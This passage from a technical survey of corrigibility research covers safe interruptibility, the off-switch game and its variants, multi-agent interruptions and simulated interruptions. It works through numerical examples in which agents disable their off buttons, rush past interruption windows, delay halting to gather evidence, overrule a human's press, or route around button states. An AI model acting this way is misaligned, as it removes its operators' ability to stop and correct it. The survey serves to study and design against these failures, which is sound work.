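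### What the proofs assume

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa need a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The learning rate must shrink, though not too fast. The agent must gradually stop taking random actions but still try every action in every state infinitely often.

The reachability assumption rules out an off state, since an agent can't leave one. The theorems therefore cover pauses but not permanent shutdown. They also apply only in the limit as learning continues forever, so they don't establish how an agent behaves towards its button after a finite time, such as a week.

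Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker, averaged version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. No computer could run this agent, but the result is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent reward-seeker must resist interruption.

### The delay already in the model

θ looks like a technical detail, but it introduces a delay. Orseau and Armstrong stress in a remark that θ and I don't describe how likely a person is to press the button. They describe how likely the agent is to be interrupted *once someone has pressed it*. If θ is 0.5, half of all presses do nothing at the first step.

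The paper doesn't calculate the resulting delay, but it follows from the definition. If the button stays pressed and θ is roughly constant, the chance that no interruption has begun after k steps is (1 − θ)^k. At θ = 0.5, this is about 3% after five steps. One of the paper's schedules for θ is 1 − 1/log t, with the natural logarithm. At step one million, 1/log t is about 0.07, so the agent ignores about 7% of presses for at least one step and about 0.5% for at least two.

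An agent that obeys the button at one step may also return to its own policy at the next, with the button still down, because the model draws a new random number at every step to determine whether the agent obeys. At θ = 0.93, the chance that it obeys for ten steps in a row is about 48%. The published scheme does not make an interruption persist once it has begun, although a designer could add this.

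An agent needs this randomness to learn, because it can't learn the value of an action it is always prevented from taking. If θ is 1 from the start in Theorem 8's example, the agent never tries a in s₂, and its estimate for that action stays at the initial guess. If that guess is 0, going to s₂ looks worth at most 1.45, compared with 1.8 for staying in s₁, so even a Q-learning agent would avoid the interruption.

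Another schedule sets θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, the agent ignores 10% of presses on its hundredth visit to a state and all presses on its first. This is a drawback because people are most likely to need the button in unfamiliar situations. With c′ = 0.01, the agent ignores only 1% of presses on the first visit, and the theorem still holds. However, while the button is down, the agent tries its own actions in that state a hundred times less often, so it learns much more slowly there.

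The idealised agent's delay is worse because it needs long stretches of uninterrupted exploration. With its original rate of exploration, θ could rise only as fast as 1 − 1/log(log t), and the agent would still ignore about 38% of presses at step one million. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often to bring that share back to 7%.

These schedules are slow because they allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, expect that practical systems could use faster ones. Once an agent has finished learning, its designers can remove the delay by setting θ to 1, so the trade-off between a prompt stop and unbiased learning affects only agents that keep learning while they work.

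### Leaving before the interruption starts

In the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa, the interruption initiation function I depends only on the agent's current state, so an agent that moves on before the interruption takes effect may escape it. Suppose a press works only while a robot is crossing a yard, and takes effect at each step with probability θ = 0.5. A robot that crosses in one step escapes half the time, and one that takes three steps escapes 12.5% of the time.

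This gives Sarsa an incentive to rush. Suppose a completed crossing earns a reward of 10, an interrupted one earns nothing, and rushing subtracts 1 for wear. Without interruptions, the slow crossing is worth 10 and the fast one 9, but with interruptions the values fall to 1.25 and 4. If we treat each crossing as a separate episode and ignore discounting, Sarsa learns to rush. Q-learning still crosses slowly, because its estimates leave out the interruptions. It has no incentive to avoid the button press, but it may still do so if its task takes it through the yard quickly.

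The obvious remedy is to keep a button press in effect wherever the agent goes. Orseau and Armstrong's general definition allows this because I can depend on the whole history. They restrict I to the current state mainly to simplify the proofs. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' version, I depends on whether the button is pushed or released.

Safe interruptibility doesn't help if the agent reaches a state where operators can't interrupt it. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) points out that earlier work implicitly assumed operators can interrupt the agent in any state. In the paper's example, operators can interrupt the agent only in state y, and an attacker tampers with its sensors so that a harmful state, z, looks like y. An agent that always takes the action it thinks best keeps repeating the action that suits y, and stays stuck in z.

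The proposed solution is for the agent never to stop taking some random actions. If it has two actions and picks one at random 10% of the time, it has a 5% chance per step of taking the action that leads out of z, so it needs 20 steps on average to get back to where the button works. That is a long latency, but an agent that took no random actions would never get back. The agent loses some reward in normal operation by acting randomly, and the designers must prevent it from randomly choosing actions such as driving off a cliff.

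### Why an announced interruption is a different problem

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent gets no warning of an interruption. If an interruption comes every night at 2 a.m., or operators announce one in advance, Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to prepare for it and not resist it. They suspect that this needs a completely different solution.

By definition, a safely interruptible agent ends up acting like the best agent in a world without interruptions. In that world, a notice of an interruption at 2 a.m. has no consequences, so the agent has no reason to give up anything because of it.

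The following example is not from their paper. A robot is holding a heavy load when it receives notice of an interruption. Lowering the load first reduces the robot's reward by 1 unit. If the robot freezes with the load in the air, the load falls and the reward drops by 20. The pause itself reduces the reward by 6 because of lost work, and disabling the button reduces it by 2.

| What the robot does after the notice | Value if no interruption comes | Value if it comes |
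|---|---|---|
| Keeps working | 0 | −26 |
| Lowers the load | −1 | −7 |
| Disables the button | −2 | −2 |

Q-learning acts according to the middle column and keeps working. It learns that freezing with a raised load loses 20, but it assigns that loss only to the action "freeze", which its own policy would never choose, so the loss never lowers the value of having the load in the air. Sarsa, with θ close to 1, acts according to the last column and disables the button. Neither algorithm lowers the load, which is what the operators want.

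The same information that would make the robot prepare for the interruption also makes it resist. To get preparation without resistance, the designers have to separate the damage from the lost work. They could subtract 20 from the robot's reward for having a load in the air at the announced time, whether or not the interruption comes. Lowering the load is then the best policy even in a world without interruptions, so Q-learning would learn it, and the robot would gain nothing by disabling the button.

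Langlois and Everitt make a similar point about self-damage. In one of their tests, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Some algorithms avoided the whisky and others left an off switch alone, but none did both. They note that an algorithm can do both if the designer chooses which interventions to treat as part of the environment.

A penalty for the raised load still leaves some incentive to manipulate. The robot now loses 1 unit when it gets the notice, because it then lowers the load. It would therefore block the notice if it would lose less than 1 unit by doing so. Designers would also have to foresee each kind of damage and set a penalty for it.

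### Later work on warnings and known stopping times

There is little later work on announced interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a simple test of interruptibility, but its score can be invalid if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming. The closest research is on time limits, which engineers use in training for practical reasons unrelated to corrigibility.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents that know how much time is left with agents that don't. In one example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, but every later step in the trap gives a reward of -1. An agent that knows the time limit waits until the last moment and then jumps. In a simulated one-legged hopping task, such agents learned to throw themselves forward just before time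 ran out, which the researchers call a "photo finish". Nothing that happened after the stop affected their reward, so they used the warning to take risks.

Pardo and colleagues also tested a method for tasks that should continue beyond the time limit. When time runs out, the learning algorithm adds the estimated value of continuing from the final state. An agent trained this way in episodes of 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps. Such an agent would not jump into the trap at the end, because continuing from the trap has a low value.

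That helps somewhat towards a tidy stop, but it prepares the agent to continue working rather than to be switched off. A robot holding a load in the air can easily carry on with its task, but that is a bad position in which to leave it idle for an hour. For an announced interruption, the final value would have to reflect what happens to the work while the agent is off.

Another line of research deliberately makes the agent avoid termination. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) model a passenger who becomes increasingly uncomfortable in a self-driving car and eventually takes over. Each action adds a hidden cost, and the chance of termination at each step rises with the total. The chance is about 12% when the total is 2 below a threshold, 50% at the threshold, and 88% at 2 above it. The agent estimates the hidden costs from when terminations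 do and don't happen, and uses those estimates in planning.

If the passenger's discomfort is a fair measure of bad driving, this is useful, and the warehouse robot would be wrong to ignore it. But the running total also gives the agent advance notice of a stop. The model allows negative costs, so an agent can make up for earlier mistakes and lower the chance of termination. It could then drive badly while the total is low and carefully when it is high. The approach is therefore better suited to stops that express a preference about the task than to stops that people must be able to make for any reason.

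Recent guidance focuses more on what an agent should do *after* an interruption. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, allows an interrupted agent to pause its work, cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint and report its status. Finishing the current operation because a deadline is close counts as a failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for a range of interventions, from slowing an agent down to terminating it, and for someone to be responsible for reversing its effects. Both documents describe what a good stop involves in practice, but they don't show how to train an agent that has no incentive to avoid being stopped.

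### Several agents learning from each other's interruptions

With more than one agent, even an agent that learns nothing from its own interruptions can learn from another agent's. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because Adam doesn't dare to brake when it is close behind him. Adam's button still works, but he may press it late or not at all, even when he needs to brake on a snowy road.

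The original definition compares an agent with the best possible policy, but when there are several learning agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead define dynamic safe interruptibility, which places a condition on each update. Given the current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new estimate must not depend on θ. The agents must also explore everything despite interruptions.

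Agents that observe everyone's actions meet this condition if they use an update rule like Q-learning's, but agents that see only their own actions don't. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if they match, and that interruptions push the first towards 0 and the second towards 1. If the second already prefers 1 and acts at random 10% of the time, the first agent's choice of 0 earns the reward 5% of the time without interruptions. When interruptions occur with probability θ = 0.9, it earns the reward only 0.5% of the time. The first agent can't tell that interruptions caused the drop, so it underestimates the value of choosing 0.

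The solution is to tell every agent, at the end of each step, whether an interruption affected any agent, and to leave the affected steps out of learning. However, deleting experience can bias an agent's value estimates. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* describes an agent choosing between action a, worth γ/3, and action b, worth γ/2. Action a sometimes leads to a bad state where an interruption always occurs. If the designers delete every episode with an interruption, they remove these bad outcomes from the data, and the estimate for a doubles to 2γ/3. The agent then prefers a and is interrupted more often.

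El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this because, in their model, whether a step is interrupted depends on the state and the actions, not on the step's outcome. A delay can break that condition. If an operator sees a near-crash and the system marks the step that led to it as interrupted, the deletions again remove mainly bad outcomes. The proof also assumes that the signal arrives before the update. If it arrives one step late, the agent learns from the interrupted step and discards a normal one.

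Stopping a group of agents takes more than stopping each member. If ten agents receive a stop command at once and θ is 0.93 for each, the chance that all ten obey at the first step is about 48%. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds that agents may have delegated work to others, so operators must track every process an agent has started. The paper also says operators need a safe way to resume if the interruption turns out to be unwarranted.

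### Hiding the interruption from the agent

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, take literally the idea of learning as if no interruption happened. When someone presses the button in their design, the robot's sensors and motor commands switch to a simulation, where the agent continues its task and collects reward. Meanwhile, a person steers the real robot to safety.

Switching the agent back from the simulation to the real robot is harder, because the robot may now be far from its work and the agent would lose reward on the way back. Riedl and Harrison make a copy of the agent that can't learn and let it steer the real robot. The original stays in the simulation until the copy reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever observed, and then takes over again.

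They tested this in a small grid where an agent earned 10 points per step in one cell and lost 1 per step elsewhere. Each trial lasted 1,000 steps, and a simulated human regularly pressed the button:

| Condition | Reward per trial | Disables the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
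| Interruptions hidden by simulation | 9,967 | No |
| Hidden, but with an immediate switch back | 9,758 | No |

The agent in the third row used Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong had proved safely interruptible. The difference probably arose because the human moved this agent by remote control, so the interruption changed the agent's position without counting as one of the agent's actions. The theorem applies only if the learning algorithm records forced actions as the agent's own.

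The last row shows why the slow switch back matters. With the button in a different place and no penalty for being in other cells, the agent with the immediate switch learned to disable the button every time, while the agent with the slow switch did not. The real robot was away from its work or on its way back for 263 steps of each trial, but the agent's estimates did not reflect this.

Hiding the interruption from the agent lets humans take control of the robot at once while the agent continues to run in the simulation. But the agent can't prepare for an interruption it never learns about, and giving it advance notice would defeat the method, so someone else has to lower the load.

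The simulation also has to match reality closely. If the task is harder in the simulation, the agent may learn to associate the button with worse results and avoid it, and if the task is easier, the agent may seek interruptions. A small grid is trivial to copy, but Riedl and Harrison say more realistic worlds need further experiments. They offer no guarantee for an agent that can inspect or change the code that reroutes its sensors.

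## The off-switch game when the robot can still act after the press

Utility indifference and safe interruptibility are meant to produce an agent with no reason to care about its button, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to give a robot a reason to want one. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is, so a press gives it useful evidence.

### The moves and payoffs

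The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **a**: act without asking, for example by disabling the switch. The payoff is U.
- **w(a)**: propose the action and wait. If the human lets the robot go ahead, the payoff is U. If the human presses the button, the payoff is 0.
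- **s**: switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

The robot and the human receive the same payoff. In this game, pressing the button halts the robot immediately, before it has carried out any part of the action. Both players then receive 0, and the game ends.

The deference incentive, Δ, is how much the robot gains by waiting instead of taking its next best option. If π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead, then

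Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Suppose a robot could reorganise a storeroom. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to this being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A rational human would allow the reorganisation if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and Δ is 6 − 2 = 4.

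Theorem 1 generalises this. With a rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If E[U] is at least 0, Δ equals the expected harm the human would prevent, E[max(−U, 0)]. If E[U] is below 0, the robot's next best option is to switch itself off, and Δ equals the expected benefit it would miss, E[max(U, 0)].

The result depends on the human pressing the switch *because* the action is bad. If lightning hit the switch half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1 in the storeroom example, and the robot would do better to protect itself from the lightning.

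### Humans who make mistakes

A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human, so waiting is optimal only if the human is rational (Corollary 1). If the robot is sure the action is worth 10 and the human presses the button by mistake 1% of the time, waiting is worth 9.9, so the robot acts without asking.

For a robot that is uncertain, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake:

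π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

At β close to 0 the human almost always chooses correctly, and at a very large β the choice is close to a coin toss. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then by Theorem 2

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's judgment, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random.

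Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found that the robot waits if and only if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). With μ = 2 and σ = 10, it waits for any β up to 25. At β = 25, the human approves an action worth +10 only about 60% of the time, so a very uncertain robot will defer to a very unreliable human. With the same μ but σ = 2, the robot waits only if β is at most 1, which means the human has to judge an action worth +2 correctly at least 88% of the time.

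A robot that exaggerates its uncertainty produces less value for its owner, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. Sometimes the robot should also ignore the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

### When part of the action happens before the halt

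The following extension, which does not come from the paper, adds a stop interval by changing a single payoff.

Suppose the robot starts work when it informs the human, and completes a share λ of the action before it halts. The payoff after a press is then λU instead of 0. For example, an action might take 20 steps, with its effects building up evenly. If the human presses at the start, a latency of 15 steps gives λ = 0.75.

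A rational human still presses exactly when U is negative, since part of a harm is better than all of it. In the storeroom example, waiting is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10λ = 6 − 4λ, and acting without asking is still worth 2. Δ is therefore 4(1 − λ), which falls to 2 at λ = 0.5. For any robot with E[U] at or above 0,

Δ = (1 − λ) · E[max(−U, 0)]

The delay weakens the robot's reason to wait but doesn't reverse it unless asking also has a downside, which it usually does in practice. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household robot that asks before picking up each mug, which would be safe but so annoying as to be practically useless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) subtracts a penalty from the payoff for deferring. A robot that already knows what a rational human wants then does worse by deferring than by taking its best immediate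 option, by exactly that penalty. If the penalty for asking is 1 in the storeroom example, the robot bypasses the human once λ exceeds 0.75.

If the robot expects the action to do more harm than good, delay can instead lead it to switch itself off without consulting the human. With the odds reversed, the reorganisation is worth +10 with probability 0.4 and −10 with probability 0.6. The robot's best alternative to consulting the human is now to switch itself off before it starts, so Δ = 4 − 6λ. At λ = 0.8, Δ is −0.8, and the robot switches itself off even though the human might well have approved the action.

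| λ | Δ if P(good) = 0.6 | Δ if P(good) = 0.6 and asking costs 1 | Δ if P(good) = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The robot also has a reason to make itself quicker to stop. With P(good) = 0.6, cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the value of waiting from 4 to 5, so the robot would give up as much as 1 unit for that reduction. An agent under utility indifference would give up nothing. The off-switch robot cares about the delay because it shares the human's loss, but how much it cares depends on its own estimate of the harm. If it gives only a 1% chance that the action is worth −10, the same reduction is worth 0.025 to it.

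Stopping halfway can be worse than the formula implies. A storeroom with half its shelves emptied onto the floor may be less useful than either layout. Suppose that λ = 0.5 and cleaning up after an interrupted job subtracts a further 3. Stopping the bad reorganisation gives −5 − 3 = −8, which is still better than −10, so the human presses and Δ is 0.8. If the clean-up subtracts 6, stopping gives −11, so a rational human lets the robot finish and Δ is 0.

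### Choosing again after the press

In Freedman and Gleave's version of the game, a press only asks the robot to halt, and the robot decides how to respond. The results below come from making the same change to the original one-round game, which again extends the published model.

After a press, the robot can now either halt, which yields utility 0, or carry out the action anyway, which yields U. It halts if E[U | press], the action's expected utility given that the human pressed, is at most 0.

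Whether it would have deferred in the first place depends on the same quantity. If E[U] is at least 0, the alternative to waiting is to act without asking. When the human doesn't press, both options give U. When the human presses, waiting gives 0 in the original game and acting gives U. The whole difference therefore comes from the presses:

Δ = −P(press) · E[U | press]

So, assuming that presses sometimes happen, Δ is at least 0 exactly when E[U | press] is at most 0. A robot that would defer beforehand therefore also complies after a press, provided that it learns nothing else in between. This also holds if E[U] is below 0. Such a robot defers only if it expects the action to be worthwhile given approval, and since it expects the action to be bad on average, it must expect it to be bad given a press.

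However, Δ is no longer a good measure of corrigibility once the robot can choose again. Suppose the human in the storeroom example decides by coin toss. In the original game, waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2, so the robot bypasses the human. If the robot can choose again, it loses nothing by waiting and leaves the switch alone, but only because it can ignore the human's answer and still get 2.

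In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of choice in a repeated game where the human gives an order and the robot decides whether to follow it. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. With a less reliable human, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned about the human, until it followed only the optimal orders.

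### What the robot learns before it halts

An interval between press and halt gives the robot time to find evidence against the press. Take the storeroom example with P(good) = 0.6 and a human who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. The human presses in two cases: by mistake when the action is good, with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and correctly when it is bad, with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Therefore

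E[U | press] = (0.06 × 10 − 0.36 × 10) / 0.42 ≈ −7.1

The robot should halt. But suppose it receives a signal before halting that is nine times as likely if the action is good as if it is bad, and that the signal's errors are independent of the human's. The press had lowered the odds that the action is good from 6:4 to 1:6. The signal raises them to 9:6, restoring the probability to 0.6. The expected utility of continuing is then +2, so the robot continues.

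The press and the signal are equally strong evidence here, so they cancel out, and the robot returns to the belief it had before it asked.

If the robot knows such a signal may be coming, it also has a reason to delay its halt. Suppose a sensor is right 90% of the time. After the press, the chance that it reports "good" is about 21%, and in that case continuing is worth 2, so waiting for the sensor is worth about 0.43. If each extra step reduces the payoff by 0.1, the robot will delay halting for up to four steps. It does so because it is trying to do what is best for the human, not because it wants to survive or has a goal of its own.

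A second press could restore compliance. If the human looks again and presses again, and mistakes in the two presses would be independent, the odds that the action is good fall from 9:6 back to 1:6 and the robot halts. The second press adds much less evidence if the same misunderstanding could cause both. If the human never makes mistakes, no signal can change the robot's decision, because a single press rules out that the action is good.

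Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a related limitation of their game: the human is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it can, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same point. If the sensor is right 95% of the time and the robot can read it only with the switch disabled, disabling the switch is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5, compared with 5 for deferring to the human. A long enough stop interval would remove this reason to disable the switch, since the robot could read the sensor after the press. But the robot would then follow the sensor even when the human had told it to stop.

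The other source of information can also be the human. In one of Freedman and Gleave's examples, the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot has one action worth −1 and another worth 1. It proposes the bad one, and the human responds with "shut off". The robot does nothing for the rest of that round and proposes the other action in the next. With 99 rounds left, this has a higher expected utility than shutting off. Their remedy is to give the human a third response, "wait", which rejects the proposal without asking for a shutdown. "Shut off" then means that no other action is worth trying either, so the robot has no reason to stay on. The remedy relies on the human choosing the right response, which may be difficult in an emergency.

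### False alarms weaken a press

The example above uses a single error rate, but a human might press too often or too rarely. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) model these errors separately in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They object that the original paper's irrational human isn't a proper player in game theory, and that its normal distributions and noisy choices are often unrealistic. Their human is always rational but has a random utility function, which is sometimes the true one and sometimes its exact opposite.

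The robot's best move then depends on five numbers: the probability that U is at least 0, its average value when it is and when it isn't, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each of those two cases. Waiting is worth

P(good) · P(correct | good) · E[U | good] + P(bad) · P(wrong | bad) · E[U | bad]

This calculation assumes that the size of U doesn't affect the chance of a mistake once its sign is known. The noisily rational human violates that assumption, so the five numbers are less general than Wängberg and colleagues suggest.

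When a robot can act after a press, stopping a good action and failing to stop a bad one have very different effects. In the storeroom example, again with P(good) = 0.6, suppose a lenient operator never stops a good reorganisation but misses 30% of the bad ones. If this operator presses, the action is certainly bad, and nothing the robot learns later can change that. Now suppose a cautious operator stops every bad reorganisation but also 30% of the good ones. After this operator presses, the odds that the action is good are 0.18 to 0.40, and E[U | press] is about −3.8. The robot will then continue if it finds evidence that favours the action by more than about 2.2 to 1.

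People would often want an operator to press when in doubt. But the more readily operators do so, the less evidence each press provides, and the more easily a robot that treats the press only as evidence will overrule it. Operators could help by saying why they pressed, so that the robot doesn't mistake a precaution for a judgment about the action.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

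The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and find that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human may avoid its off switch.

In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely:

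| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. The human can then infer from a request that the code is modern.

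If the assistant knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, or can tell the human everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which partial improvements, such as the human knowing more or the assistant being able to send more messages, make the assistant wait less often.

Their game also ends with the human's choice. An assistant that could choose again after a press would do even better, according to a short calculation that is not in the paper. Suppose the assistant always asks, and the human refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, as before, so the answer reveals the version. An assistant with legacy code runs it after a refusal, for +3, and holds it back after an approval, avoiding the −1. With modern code, it does as the human says. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2,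 the most that anyone could achieve with full information.

This assistant never bypasses the human, but with legacy code it always does the opposite of what the human tells it. The policy works only if the version number is the human's sole reason for pressing. If the human refused for some other reason, such as wanting to keep the files, running the code could be a serious mistake. The assistant would do better to use the interval to explain that its code is legacy and ask again, so that the human could make the final decision with the same information.

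### Can uncertainty guarantee deference?

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that Theorem 1 needs assumptions too strong for a guarantee. Suppose an AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her preferences. But if her answer is misleading with probability ε, the expected value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2%, Rob books without asking.

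At ε = 2%, Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer if he could then choose freely. He would lose nothing by hearing it, because he would book either way. By the formula for E[U | press], he still expects the booking to be worth about +2.8 after a refusal. Neth concludes that wanting to learn is different from being willing to defer.

Neth's second criticism is that some agents don't want to learn. In standard decision theory, free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation. This can fail for agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, that can't assign precise probabilities, or that aren't certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Correct updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent might well doubt that it will update correctly.

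If a press halts the robot automatically, the robot may bypass the human because the press could be misleading. If a press only requests a halt, the robot can ignore misleading presses, so they give it no reason to avoid being asked. An information-averse agent may still prefer not to hear the request.

One could reply that Rob shouldn't defer if Alice's answers are unreliable enough, and Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning can be sensible if he starts with sensible beliefs. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly. If they have to specify the robot's initial beliefs correctly instead, the task may be just as hard. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* raises the related problem of a robot whose model of the human is wrong.

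A result by Milli and colleagues suggests a partial remedy, which is to have the robot estimate preferences only from the human's orders and ignore its own initial beliefs. With mild restrictions, such a robot follows the first order it receives if some possible set of preferences would make that order the best one. In the hotel example, it would obey Alice's refusal because it would ignore its 90% confidence that she wants the hotel. Its owner would lose some value whenever that confidence was justified. The robot may also start to disobey after many orders.

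Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, respond to a similar list of criticisms. Their model assumes that humans sometimes state the wrong preference. In their 1,000 simulations, a robot that used only its best estimate of the human's utility never deferred to the human, but robots that approximated their uncertainty about it sometimes did. The paper adds that humans have no reason to lie to a robot whose only aim is to satisfy their preferences.

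These are good reasons to build uncertainty into a robot, but they don't restore the guarantee. Benavoli and colleagues prove only that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to defer to an error-prone human, and Neth's example shows that it isn't sufficient.

### An assistance game with BLOCK and CAUSE

The off-switch game has no separate move for obeying or disobeying a shutdown instruction. Benavoli and colleagues add this in a second game, where the human first tells the robot to "shut down" or "stay on". The robot can then follow the instruction by keeping to the status quo (DoN), stay on while doing some task (BLOCK), shut itself down (CAUSE), or leave the decision to the human (DEF).

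They require three things:

1. After "shut down", BLOCK is never the best move.
2. After "stay on", CAUSE is never the best move.
3. Preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task, and preferences about the task don't depend on shutdown.

Under the third requirement, the robot's utility is the sum of one number for its shutdown status and another for its task. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the first two requirements can then both hold only if the number for shutdown depends on the instruction. For example, the robot could receive a bonus for following the instruction. If its designers train it on examples that leave out the instruction, it may learn that shutdown is always good or always bad, and so try to cause or prevent it.

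The bonus must exceed anything the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. If the bonus is 50 and each unfinished job is worth 10, the robot shuts down when four jobs are left but blocks the shutdown when six are left. No finite bonus is large enough for every possible number of jobs. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank obedience first and use the task only to break ties. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses a similar ranking and extends its guarantees to several rounds.

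Ranking shutdown instructions above the task solves the problem of new evidence during the stop interval. In the off-switch game, the robot halts because it thinks the action is bad, so a signal that the action is good can reverse that decision. With the ranking, such a signal changes only the task's value, which can't outweigh an instruction to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues assume that human error affects only judgments about tasks, because the choice between shutdown and staying on is simple enough to get right. That seems reasonable for most deliberate presses, but less so for an accidental press or one by a toddler.

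As in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the ranking doesn't by itself make the robot stop quickly. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they don't consider time, and their model records only whether the robot shuts down. If the robot could take up to a hundred steps to shut down while still earning reward from its task, it would take all hundred steps.

If the designers rank faster shutdowns above slower ones, the crane robot from the discussion of utility indifference would drop its load to save a single step, however much damage that caused, because the damage would count only as a tie-breaker. A deadline works better. If any halt within three steps counts as full obedience, the robot has just enough time to lower its load and a reason to do so.

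A deadline that suits the crane is too long for a robot that could stop safely in one step, because that robot would use the other two steps to continue its task. The designers would therefore want a different deadline for each task, which conflicts with the requirement that preferences about shutdown not depend on the task.

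## Multi-round models in which the stop itself still takes one step

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so the robot has no time to stay away from its button, erode its operators' control or build other agents. The four models below let the agent make more decisions and do some or all of these things. But in each model, the agent is still off one step after a stop command takes effect.

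### Going around the button

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey studies an AI that learns what a human wants but may contain a programming error. At each step the human recommends an action and the AI decides what to do. Shutting down is one of the actions, but the AI can take it only in certain situations, called button states.

The AI chooses between a safe option, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. The AI has a 10% chance of having a sign error that makes it take the two possible values to be 2 and 54. Both numbers are above 1, so a faulty AI picks the risky option whatever recommendation it receives. In 5% of cases the AI is faulty and the risky option is bad, which contributes −2.5 to the human's expected utility. The other 95% contribute at most 1.9, so the human would be better off without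 the AI.

Now suppose the AI passes through a button state on its way to the risky option. If the AI can decide whether to obey a shutdown order, a faulty AI ignores it. If its programmers hard-code it to obey, the human can recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the AI reaches the button state anyway. A working AI then yields 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9.

This protection fails if another path leads around the button state. The faulty AI takes that path because the human might order a shutdown at the button. Carey tries two payments as a remedy:

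- **A reward of 100 for shutting down.** Even a working AI now heads for the button and shuts itself down, so the human gets 0.
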